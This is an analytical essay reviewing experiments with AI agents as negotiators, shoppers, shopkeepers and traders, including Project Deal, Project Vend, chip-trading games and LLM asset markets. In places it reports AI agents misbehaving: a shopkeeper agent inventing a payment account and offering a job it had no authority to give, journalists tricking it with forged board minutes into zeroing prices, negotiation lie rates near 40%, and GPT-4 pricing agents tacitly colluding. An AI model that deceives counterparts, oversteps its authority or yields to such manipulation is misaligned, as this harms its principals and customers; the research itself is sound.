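Project Deal could not measure how well the agents understood their principals, because nobody had recorded what the principals wanted in a form that allowed a comparison. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded with one another so that everyone could take home a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with the one their agent produced.

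The typical agent agreed with its principal on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make. Random guessing would get half right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be. But if an agent makes only the swaps its own ranking favors, and those swaps are like the pairs in the test, 39% of them will leave its principal with a book they like less.

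With both rankings, researchers can tell whether a bad result came from poor trading or from an agent misunderstanding what its user wants. Suppose Carla has a poetry book but prefers crime novels, and Dev has a crime novel but prefers poetry. If their agents know this and still fail to agree on a swap, they have traded badly. But if Carla's agent wrongly concluded from its interview with her that she prefers poetry, it is right to refuse the swap given what it believes. Asking her one more question might have prevented this mistake, whereas better bargaining would not.

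In Project Swap, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants. This supports the main argument for judging agents in real transactions, since an experiment that gives each agent its principal's exact values removes the largest source of loss in this market. Missing information may not be the largest source of loss in a purchasing contract, where the firm can state many of its needs in numbers and the other side bargains harder than a colleague swapping books.

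The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is stronger evidence on that point than Project Deal's, because the researchers varied the instructions deliberately instead of relying on what participants happened to choose. Using agents also makes this kind of repetition practical, since sixty-nine employees would not agree to trade the same books dozens of times and would remember the earlier rounds if they did.

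### Shoppers who do not say everything

Visa tested whether agents could find out what a shopper wanted by asking. It had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026). Each shopper had a list of needs, which for a television might include compatibility with a child's game console, a 30-day return window and Dolby Vision, a picture format. The shopper mentioned some of these needs and revealed the rest only if the agent asked. An agent succeeded if it bought a product that met the shopper's needs and did so within a reasonable time.

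The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. When they failed, many had bought the wrong product or had not suggested anything suitable.

| Agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two best agents, from Google and Meta | 82% |
| Claude agent, third | 76% |
| OpenAI agent, sixth | 64% |
| Five most expensive to run | 67% |
| All 22 | 57% |
| Five cheapest to run | 50% |

The order of the leading agents means little, because a lead of six points could easily be chance with so few shopping trips. Roberts reports 15 trips per agent, but 15 trips can't produce success rates of 82%, 76% or 64%. Those rates match 37, 34 and 29 successes out of 45, so each agent probably made 15 trips for each of the three products.

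The shoppers in Visa's test were also agents, and Visa had assigned their needs. The test therefore works like one of Smith's experiments, except that the agent cannot see the card stating the buyer's values. This weakens the claim that only real transactions can test whether an agent learns what its principal wants. An experimenter can hide the principal's values from the agent, let the agent ask questions, and still score the result exactly.

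Unlike many real shoppers, a simulated shopper has a complete list of preferences. People often discover what they want while they shop, and some change their minds when they see the price. An agent's questions may even shape the preferences it is trying to discover, as a salesperson's do. Researchers have no list to check against when they judge how well an agent learns what such people want, so they need real people who will live with the purchase.

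### Shopkeepers and their customers

A shop owner usually wants the shop to make money, and that goal is easy to state. The experiments with AI shopkeepers show that an agent can know this goal and still act mostly in its customers' interest.

In the first of them, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office in early 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful goods. But it lost money in several ways:

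- It passed up easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said it would keep the request in mind.
- It sold at a loss. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, a novelty that employees had started ordering, without checking what they cost.
- It gave in to customers. It handed out discount codes to anyone who pressed for them, and gave some goods away. After a customer questioned a 25% employee discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were employees, it announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days.
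- It made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent and suggested that the agent's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please customers.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. The shop ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its prompt told it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks became rare. A second agent acted as chief executive and set targets, and discounts fell by about 80%. However, the chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds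 tripled.

No one can say how much each change helped, because the models, tools and prompts all changed during the experiment and employees also grew tired of pushing for discounts. Anthropic judges that the required checks were among the most useful changes and that the chief executive may have done more harm than good.

Most of the remaining mistakes happened only when a customer tried something inventive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

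Then Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* try the system. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 of them joined the Slack channel, and that they twice talked the agent into cutting all its prices to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by producing fake board meeting notes saying its AI supervisor had been suspended. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which it gave away, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

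The newsroom trial is a small piece of the field data that Smith asked critics of laboratory experiments to produce. It does not contradict Liang and Xu's finding that the flagship models signed no loss-making contracts in negotiations, because it involved different models and a different task. But it does show that agents can lose money to forged board minutes, a risk that a negotiation with fixed rules cannot test.

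### Larger businesses, still losing money

Andon Labs has since moved on to stores and cafés run by agents (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). At one of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, the agent received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the store was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Many new shops lose money in their first months, so the losses are weak evidence about the agent's ability without a comparable store run by a person.

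The same weakness is worse in the company's newest test. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on November 30, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses including $503 for a business selling same-day funeral programs, which made two sales, and $177 for one called Santa Picked Up, which made four.

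GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales and lost $89 on average, but it still came first, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. A program that left the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. Over 77 hours, a ranking by profit mainly rewards not spending, since advertising costs money immediately and a business may need weeks to earn it back. The test shows that current models cannot reliably make a quick profit from scratch. Few human founders could either, though nobody has given a group of them the same 77-hour test.

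### Friendly traders and missing controls

Critics can object that although the goods in these experiments are real, the participants don't behave like ordinary buyers and sellers. Project Deal's participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading with colleagues they would see again, on a budget from their employer. One asked his agent to come across as nice and "not a haggler". That is sensible among colleagues, but it makes the prices a poor guide to what a supplier would charge. Anthropic acknowledges that its participants selected themselves and that the market was not especially competitive. The newsroom had the opposite bias, since its journalists were trying to break the system, which most customers would not do.

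The companies also have an interest in the results. Anthropic sells both Opus and Haiku, and the finding that a stronger model gets better deals favors the more expensive product. Visa wants to process payments for shopping agents. Anthropic has published many unflattering results about its shopkeeper, and results from random assignment are less open to wishful interpretation than anecdotes. Still, Anthropic chose the models, the participants and the measures. If an outside group repeated Project Deal with several providers' models, the results would be stronger evidence than another internal trial.

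Project Deal's comparison between models also relies on deals that nobody carried out. It comes from the two mixed markets, whereas employees exchanged goods only in the market where every agent ran on Opus. No seller had to hand over the broken bike for $38, for example. This matters less for the survey, because participants ranked the results without knowing which market's deals would be carried out.

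The most serious gap is the lack of a control group, so nobody knows whether 186 deals is many or few for 69 people with more than 500 things to sell. Anthropic could have let a similar group of employees trade their own belongings by hand for a week. Those employees would have known their own tastes, and none would have bought a snowboard identical to one they already owned. They might also have made fewer deals, since most people would rather do something else than haggle over a $12 item. An agent that saves them that time may be worth having even if it gets a slightly worse price.

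A purpose-built algorithm would have been an even easier control to run. The interviews had already collected asking prices, minimum prices and what people would pay for the things they wanted. A short program could have used those numbers to match buyers with sellers and split the difference on price, without any messages. If it had done as well as the agents, their main contribution would have been the interview. Any shortfall would have measured what the bargaining added, such as finding a buyer for something that nobody had thought to ask for.

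## Whether equal payoffs mean equal decision-making

Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game has both controls that Project Deal lacked: people trading for themselves and a purpose-built program. In the three-color version, LLM agents reached 62% of the ceiling and people reached 59%. The researchers concluded that equal performance can hide important differences in how agents bargain. They have strong evidence that the bargaining differed, but weaker evidence that performance was equal.

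### Nine turns of trading

The three players take turns in a fixed random order, three turns each. On each turn, a player offers some chips of one color for some of another, such as 3 green for 7 red. The other two decide privately and at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, the game picks one of them at random to make the trade. Everyone can see who holds which chips, but nobody knows what the chips are worth to anyone else.

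The simplest version uses green and red chips, and larger versions add blue and then purple. Each added color makes it harder to choose an offer. With two colors, a player starts with about 37 possible offers that would be profitable and might appeal to someone else. That number rises to about 121 with three colors and about 251 with four.

For each version, 24 groups of people played two games each, giving the agents 48 games to replay. The LLM agents ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024 and now long outdated, and each type of player traded only with its own type. The researchers tried a plain prompt based on the instructions for people and a refined one that had the model draft three offers and then choose among them.

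### Where the ceiling comes from

To find the ceiling for each game, the researchers solved a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer maximizes a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. The sum here is the total value of everyone's chips:

total value = Σ *v*(*i*, *g*) × *a*(*i*, *g*)

where *v*(*i*, *g*) is what a chip of color *g* is worth to player *i*, and *a*(*i*, *g*) is how many of them the player ends up with. The computer can choose any final holdings that meet these conditions:

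- The total number of chips of each color stays the same.
- Nobody holds fewer than zero chips of any color.
- Nobody ends with chips that are worth less to them than the ones they started with.

The last condition can lower the ceiling considerably. Suppose red chips are worth $0.20 to Mia, $0.50 to Noah and $0.90 to Omar, and green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. Moving all the red chips to Omar would add $11 of value, but he has only ten green chips to trade. Mia's ten red chips are worth $2 to her, so she needs four green chips in return. Noah needs one green chip for each red one, so Omar's other six green chips buy only six of Noah's red chips. Omar has given up $5 worth of green chips for 16 red chips worth $14.40 to him, so the ceiling is $9.40.

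Mia and Noah gain nothing from this solution. A group's score is the surplus it created divided by the ceiling, so the score does not depend on who received the surplus.

### How the Bayesian agent chooses an offer

The Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every combination of values that the other two players might have. It assumes that they accept any trade that leaves them better off, provided they have the chips. For each possible offer, it adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which at least one player would accept, and multiplies the total by its own gain from the trade. It then makes the offer with the highest expected gain.

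Suppose red chips are worth $0.80 to the agent, and it thinks each of the others is equally likely to value them at $0.20, $0.40, $0.60 or $0.80. The table compares three offers it could make.

| Offer | Accepted by players who value red at | Chance that someone accepts | Gain if accepted | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 green for 10 red | $0.20 | 44% | $5.50 | $2.41 |
| 9 green for 10 red | $0.40 or less | 75% | $3.50 | $2.63 |
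| 10 green for 8 red | $0.60 or less | 94% | $1.40 | $1.31 |

The agent offers 9 green for 10 red. If both other players refuse, neither can value red at $0.20 or $0.40, so the agent discards those values and divides the probability between $0.60 and $0.80. Its best next offer is then 10 green for 8 red. If someone accepts, the agent discards $0.60 and $0.80 for that player instead. The other players can also rule out $0.20 and $0.40 for the agent, because only a player who values red above $0.45 would profit from making the offer.

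This method picks the best single trade and does not plan for later turns. Its assumption about the other players was exactly right in this experiment, because they were all Bayesian agents that accepted any profitable trade. The assumption would be less accurate for people, who sometimes refuse profitable offers. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the game suits the Bayesian agent and may exaggerate its lead.

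### Scores in all three versions

The table gives the average share of the ceiling that each type of player reached, with the standard error in brackets.

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, refined prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro, refined prompt | Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colors | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.03) | 0.68 (0.04) | 0.42 (0.04) | 0.45 (0.05) | 0.74 (0.04) |
| Three colors | 0.59 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.64 (0.03) | 0.42 (0.03) | 0.43 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.03) |
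| Four colors | 0.54 (0.03) | 0.54 (0.02) | 0.58 (0.02) | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.73 (0.02) |

The Bayesian agents came first in every version. Among the LLMs, only GPT-4o scored close to people. With the plain prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17 or 18 points below people. The refined prompt changed scores by at most four points in either direction.

### What it takes to show a tie

Qian and colleagues report a p-value of 0.525 for the comparison between people and GPT-4o in the three-color version. A value that high is evidence of neither a difference nor equality. A study of only three games would almost never find a significant difference, no matter how much the players differed.

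To show that two types of player are equally good, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter and then rule out differences of that size. In the three-color version of the chip game, the standard error of the difference is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05, so the 95% interval extends about 0.10 on either side of the observed difference, and only differences outside that interval can be ruled out.

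| | GPT-4o's lead over people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two colors | 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.22 |
| Three colors | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| Four colors | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.07 |

Suppose a firm would not mind a difference of up to ten points. The four-color result rules out anything larger, so the firm can treat GPT-4o and people as equal in that case. The three-color result does not rule out a larger difference, because even the narrower 90% interval, which researchers normally use to test for equality, reaches 11 points. With two colors, GPT-4o may have been much better than people.

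More games would have narrowed these intervals. If GPT-4o and people were truly equal in the three-color version, the researchers would have needed about 100 games of each type, instead of 48, for an 80% chance of showing equality to within ten points, and about 400 to show it to within five. Comparing results game by game might reduce these numbers, because every type of player faced the same starting positions and some positions are harder than others.

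Several of the published p-values also do not fit the published averages. The table compares people with other players in the two-color version.

| People compared with | Difference from people | p-value implied by the averages and standard errors | p-value reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.09 | 0.18 | 0.491 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.263 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, refined prompt | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.066 |
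| Bayesian agent | +0.14 | 0.05 | 0.654 |

Gemini's average was further from people's with the plain prompt than with the refined one, and its standard error was smaller, so its p-value should be lower. The reported p-value is instead four times as high. The results for the three-color version are also inconsistent. The reported p-value for the comparison between people and GPT-4o with the refined prompt is 0.021, which would mean that GPT-4o did significantly better, but the averages imply about 0.32. One possible explanation is that the researchers tested surplus in dollars rather than as a share of the ceiling. The p-value of 0.525 for the tie does fit the averages.

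### How the offers differed

The main evidence for different decision-making comes from the offers, and the case does not depend on the scores being equal. The next table summarizes the offers for the three-color version. For refused offers, the gain is what the proposer would have earned if someone had accepted.

| | Proposer's average gain, accepted offers | Proposer's average gain, refused offers | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted offers | Chips offered per chip requested, refused offers |
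|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian agent | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o earned about a third as much from an accepted offer as people did. The 48 games produced up to 432 offers from each type of player, so chance probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. GPT-4o groups still created about as much surplus as human groups, so either more of it must have gone to the players who accepted offers or the groups completed more trades. More trades would fit the LLM agents' high acceptance rate, whereas Bayesian agents often refused one another's offers.

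People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and in surveys after the game they often mentioned fairness and cooperation. But one-for-one trades can produce unequal gains. If Omar, who values red at $0.90, swaps a green chip for one of Mia's red chips, he gains $0.40 and she gains $0.30. If he makes the same swap with Noah, Omar gains $0.40 and Noah gains nothing. Players cannot see one another's values, so they can only check whether a trade is fair by counting chips.

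For the same reason, GPT-4o's habit of giving more chips than it asked for is weak evidence of generosity. A player who gives two chips worth $0.10 each for one worth $0.90 has made a good trade. The proposer's gain is a better measure, and by that measure GPT-4o did give up a lot compared with people.

The researchers call the LLM agents' style concessionary and suggest that it comes from training on cooperative conversations or from an aversion to risk or unequal outcomes. Poor arithmetic could produce some of the same results. The prompt told the model answering an offer exactly how much its wealth would change, but the model making the offer had to calculate this itself. In the two-color version, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 on the offers it made that were accepted, which looks more like a mistake than a concession because its instructions said never to propose a trade at a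 loss.

Qian and colleagues' description of the Bayesian agents as aggressive is also only partly right. In their accepted offers, the agents gave almost as many chips as they requested, and their groups created more total surplus than any others. Much of their advantage must therefore have come from finding trades that were worth a lot to both sides.

### Decisions that players would regret

The researchers also looked back at players' decisions to see whether a better opportunity had come up later. They sorted the decisions into three classes:

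- No regret: nothing better came up later.
- Forced regret: something better came up, but the earlier decision had made it impossible. One player accepted a trade worth $1.80 and then had too few chips left to accept one worth $2.00 on the next turn.
- Unforced regret: the player could have taken a better option and did not. In the same game, another player declined a profitable offer and was left with chips worth $14.90 instead of $15.00.

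Bayesian agents made more no-regret offers than people or LLM agents did, especially in the versions with more colors. People and LLM agents made and accepted more offers they would later regret, but declined fewer.

The Bayesian agents' good record is partly due to which offers the researchers counted. They left out offers that nobody accepted, so an agent that asks for too much and is refused has no regret counted against it as a proposer. If someone does accept such an offer, the deal is so good for the proposer that a later one is unlikely to beat it. The researchers also left out offers that would have lost the proposer money, because they could not tell whether these were mistakes or attempts to signal something. This helps the LLM agents' record, because they made many such offers, while Bayesian agents never do, and these may have been the LLM agents' worst decisions.

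Regret also depends on hindsight. Suppose the player who accepted $1.80 had thought there was a 30% chance of a $2.00 offer on the next turn, and otherwise expected nothing. Waiting would have been worth $0.60 on average, so accepting was the right decision. It counts as a regret only because the better offer arrived.

These counts are also weak evidence that LLM agents fail to plan ahead. In their discussion, Qian and colleagues infer this from high rates of forced regret, but in their results they describe the differences as relatively modest, with slightly higher counts for LLMs.

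### The same game with later models

Qian and colleagues also tried two small models that were newer than the main ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but left them out of the main analysis because, according to a footnote, they "failed to execute basic surplus-maximizing trades". The description in the appendix is milder. The models rarely proposed trades at a loss, but about 90% of their offers swapped one chip for another single chip. Such a swap can earn the proposer at most $0.90, so the models missed nearly all the large gains.

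These two models typically offered one chip for each chip they requested, as people did, so they resembled people more closely on this measure than GPT-4o did. They still created far less surplus, which shows that matching people on one process measure does not guarantee good decisions.

Five of the same researchers later got much better results from Gemini 2.5 Flash by writing a more detailed prompt. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of these agents reached 0.595 of the ceiling, "significantly outperforming" people, who reached 0.537. Both figures have an error of 0.024. If these are standard errors, as the sample size suggests, the p-value is about 0.09, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

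The human score of 0.537 is also puzzling. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to 72 groups, the total across all three versions of the original experiment. But the human scores in those three versions average about 0.58, and only the four-color score, from 24 groups, is close to 0.537. If 0.58 is the right comparison, the agents' lead was about two points.

### Does it matter how an agent earns its money?

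A firm that saves $100,000 by using a purchasing agent has no obvious reason to care whether the agent made a few bold offers or many cautious ones. Some people conclude that a difference in process matters only if it changes the payoff. They can also argue that process measures depend partly on the researcher's judgment, since someone has to decide that trading one chip for one chip is fair.

Negotiations also have so many measurable features that any two types of trader will differ on some of them. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, fits a curve to each negotiator's offers and measures how its concessions are spread over time and how rigidly it holds its position. Suppose one seller asks for 100, 99, 98, 75 and then 74, while another asks for 100, 93, 87, 80 and then 74. If both sell at 74, their owners are equally well off.

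Defenders of process measures reply that the next buyer may lose patience after three offers. That buyer might walk away from the first seller, whose price is 98 at that point, but accept the second seller's price of 87.

Tests in which agents trade with copies of themselves are especially likely to hide such differences. Suppose all nine offers in a chip game are accepted and each trade creates $3. A generous agent keeps $0.50 of the $3 when it makes the offer and leaves $2.50 to the player who accepts, while a tough agent does the reverse. The table shows what they earn on average.

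| Group | Each generous agent earns | Each tough agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Three generous agents | $9 | |
| Three tough agents | | $9 |
| One generous, two tough | $3 | $12 |
| Two generous, one tough | $6 | $15 |

When a generous agent plays copies of itself, it gets back as a responder what it gave away as a proposer, so it scores the same in self-play as a tough agent does. In a mixed group, it earns much less than the tough agents. GPT-4o's small gains from its own offers suggest that it would earn less than people if they traded together, even if each does equally well when trading only with its own kind.

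Liang and Xu's supply negotiations provide an example with real models. Qwen3-Max was about as efficient in self-play as the other two flagship models, but as a seller it kept the smallest share of the surplus, both in self-play and against the other two. Its self-play share therefore suggested a weakness that its efficiency did not. Self-play shares were still an imperfect guide to results against other models, because GPT-5.2 kept more than Gemini-3-Pro in self-play but less against other models.

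A difference in process can also start to matter when only the costs change. The agents' slow bargaining in those negotiations did little harm until delay reduced payoffs. Qian and colleagues suggest that people may also start to bargain harder with LLM agents if they learn that the agents concede easily.

Someone who cares only about payoffs can accept all of this and reply that the firm should test the agent against those counterparts and under those costs. Such tests would be the best evidence, but no firm can test an agent against every supplier it may meet, and suppliers change their own agents too. It is still disputed whether process measures help predict payoffs not yet observed.

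They might also show what to fix. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), for instance, separates what an agent has learned about the other side from what it does with that knowledge. It tests whether agents that can infer a counterpart's preferences adjust their concessions accordingly during a negotiation, and its title suggests that they do not. If an agent overpays for fast delivery because it never worked out that the supplier has idle trucks, it needs to ask better questions, but more questions will not help if it knew about the trucks and overpaid anyway.

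Other differences in process may harm the principal in ways that an experiment does not measure. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, measures deception alongside payoffs and reports lie rates of about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with much lower rates for xAI's models. A lie can raise the payoff in a single negotiation but later lose the firm a customer or lead to a lawsuit. If the payoff includes those later losses, a benchmark that stops when the deal closes measures only part of it.

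### An experiment that could settle it

The chip game could test whether process measures improve predictions:

1. About 20 agents, made from different models and prompts, play among copies of themselves. The researchers record each agent's score, its average gain from its own offers, the smallest gain it accepts and how often it proposes a loss.
2. One copy of each agent then joins two people, two Bayesian agents or two traders who refuse any offer that gives fewer chips than it requests. The starting positions stay the same, and the researchers record what the agent earns.
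3. The researchers use half of the agents to work out how the measures from self-play relate to earnings in the new groups.
4. They predict the earnings of the other half, once from the self-play scores alone and once with the process measures added.

A firm that wants to forecast earnings can ignore the process measures if they do not make the predictions more accurate. If they do improve the predictions, two agents with the same score can be worth different amounts to the firm, and it should look at their offers before choosing one. The original study could not test this because it had only a few types of player and never mixed them. The researchers should choose the process measures in advance, because with enough measures and only 20 agents, some measures will, by chance, seem to predict earnings.

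Existing studies already use parts of this design. *PieArena* has agents negotiate with copies of themselves and with other agents. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain in real time with either another person or a GPT-based agent. In one condition, the agent's earnings could affect another participant, which helps separate how people treat a machine from how they treat the person who benefits from it. In the chip game, the researchers could tell half of the human players that they are trading with an agent. Students guessed lower numbers when they knew their opponents were LLMs, so an agent's earnings may depend on whether people know what it is.

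The main experiment of Zhu and colleagues has come closest to seating these agents with people in the chip game. In one condition, each of three people could let the agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash take a turn for them. Players who never used it to make offers averaged 0.218 of the group's ceiling, and those who did averaged 0.201. People in the original experiment, who had no agent, averaged 0.179. An agent that creates surplus but gives much of it away would produce this pattern. The researchers point out that good bargainers who preferred to play for themselves would also produce it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because players chose whether to use the agent, but assigning it to players at random would.

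## Whether sensible agents make a well-behaved market

A firm with a good agent will use it in a market where other firms have good agents too. Most experiments test an agent alone or with copies of itself, because this is cheap and the results are easy to interpret. Exchanges and regulators also need to know what happens to prices and everyone's gains when many different agents trade with each other. Good individual results do not guarantee a good market. In the six-trader example, everyone made a profit but some of the surplus was lost.

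### A share worth exactly 14

The fundamental value of a share is what its future payments are worth to an owner who never resells it. In a bubble, people pay far more than that because they expect to resell at an even higher price. Paying 30 for a share worth 14 is a good decision for a trader who can sell it next week for 35.

In 1988, Vernon Smith and colleagues found that human traders produce bubbles and crashes even when they know what the share will pay. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues ran a later version of this experiment with 19 groups of people and with LLM agents. Each trader started with 4 shares and 100 in cash and traded for 30 periods. Each period, a share paid 0.40 or 1.00 with equal chance, or 0.70 on average, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Since 14 in cash also earns 0.70 per period, a share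 was worth 14 throughout.

Some markets had 20 copies of one model, while three mixed markets each had four agents from each of six models. The table converts the markets' squared errors into a typical distance between the price and 14.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| People (average price) | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
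| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| All six models mixed | 2.4 |

Even the worst LLM market stayed about four times closer to the fundamental value than people did. The LLM agents' strategies also varied less. Two of the three mixed markets stayed near 14, while the third formed a bubble that peaked lower than bubbles among people usually do.

The models that priced shares best when trading with copies of themselves did not earn the most in the mixed markets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished third and GPT-4o fifth, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose copies had traded well below 14, came second. But the first model ended only 3% ahead of the last, so the ranking may be due to luck.

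### Forecasters who can make themselves right

Newer models have produced much larger bubbles in a different experiment. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) recreated a 2008 study in which groups of six people forecast a price for 50 periods. The price follows the same formula as in the earlier forecasting market where high forecasts raised the price, and the fundamental value is again 60. But participants must forecast the next period's price before they know the current one. An exact forecast earns 1,300, and one that misses by more than 7 earns nothing. In the original study, five of the six groups formed bubbles, and some prices rose close to the hidden forecast limit of 1,000.

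Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in markets of six copies of the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

| Result with six copies | Models |
|---|---|
| A bubble every time | o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B, OLMO3-7B-Think |
| A bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubble, but biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and five open-weight models |
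| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |

Newer models therefore do not simply speculate more. The researchers suggest that weak models cannot extrapolate a trend well enough to create a bubble, somewhat stronger ones extrapolate aggressively, and the strongest calculate the value of 60. An experiment with Qwen3-14B supports the first part of this explanation, since the model formed bubbles with its reasoning switched on and none with it switched off. Some of the stronger models also recognized the 2008 study when asked about it, which might have helped them avoid bubbles, although o3 recognized it too and formed a bubble every time.

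The two studies' results differ partly because the traders had different reasons to care about fundamental value. In Henning and colleagues' experiment, a trader who pays 30 for a share just before the experimenters buy it back for 14 is certain to lose money. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, forecasters earn money for predicting the price, however far it is from the fundamental value of 60. If everyone else's forecasts have pushed the price to 600, a forecaster who predicted 60 earns nothing.

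The definitions of a bubble also differ. A price of 300 is five times the fundamental value, equivalent to a price of 70 in the share market. None of the LLM share markets could have stayed above 70 for three periods, given how small their average errors were. However, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports 20-round LLM markets in which prices rose above the fundamental value and fell back, whether the traders were copies of one model or a mix of models.

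### One market, six models, two outcomes

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market. When each model had traded only with its own copies, two had always formed bubbles and four never had. The mixed market was less predictable, forming a bubble in about half of 50 runs. In 12% of the runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and the bubble came later.

The four calmer models could have limited the bubbles but did not. If just two of them, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 655, but it went well beyond that. In markets made up of six copies of the same model, both had forecast 60 because the other copies did too. Such a market doesn't show how a calm model behaves when prices are rising, because its copies don't push prices up.

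To isolate this effect, the researchers placed a single GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents.

| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Earnings of each Qwen3-14B agent | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | | | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

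Both models started at 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 mini switched gradually, which slowed the bubble. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the other agents' forecasts and set its own accordingly. It earned much more, but the bubble rose and burst faster. A firm that wanted the best forecaster would therefore choose the model that made prices less steady, which a regulator would want to avoid.

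Gemini 3 Flash had some help from knowing the price formula, which it sometimes cited even though its prompt did not include it. The evidence that mixtures of models are unpredictable comes from only one combination, and the markets with five Qwen3-14B agents formed a bubble every time.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also harm a market by being patient. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not communicate and did not know that their competitor was an LLM.

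Each unit costs 1 to make, and the researchers' demand formula implies these results for a single period:

| Prices | Profit of each firm | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 and 22 | 94 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 and 34 | 73 |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | 41 and 20 | 84 |

The equilibrium price for a single period is 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. At that price, either firm could earn more for a while by undercutting the other, but if the other cut its price too, both might end up back at the equilibrium profit of 22 each. A seller who expects this has good reason to keep its price high. Customers then pay more and buy 21 fewer units than at the equilibrium price, so some of the gains from trade are lost.

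The agents' prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tried, although neither prompt mentioned cooperating with the competitor. The first prompt included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

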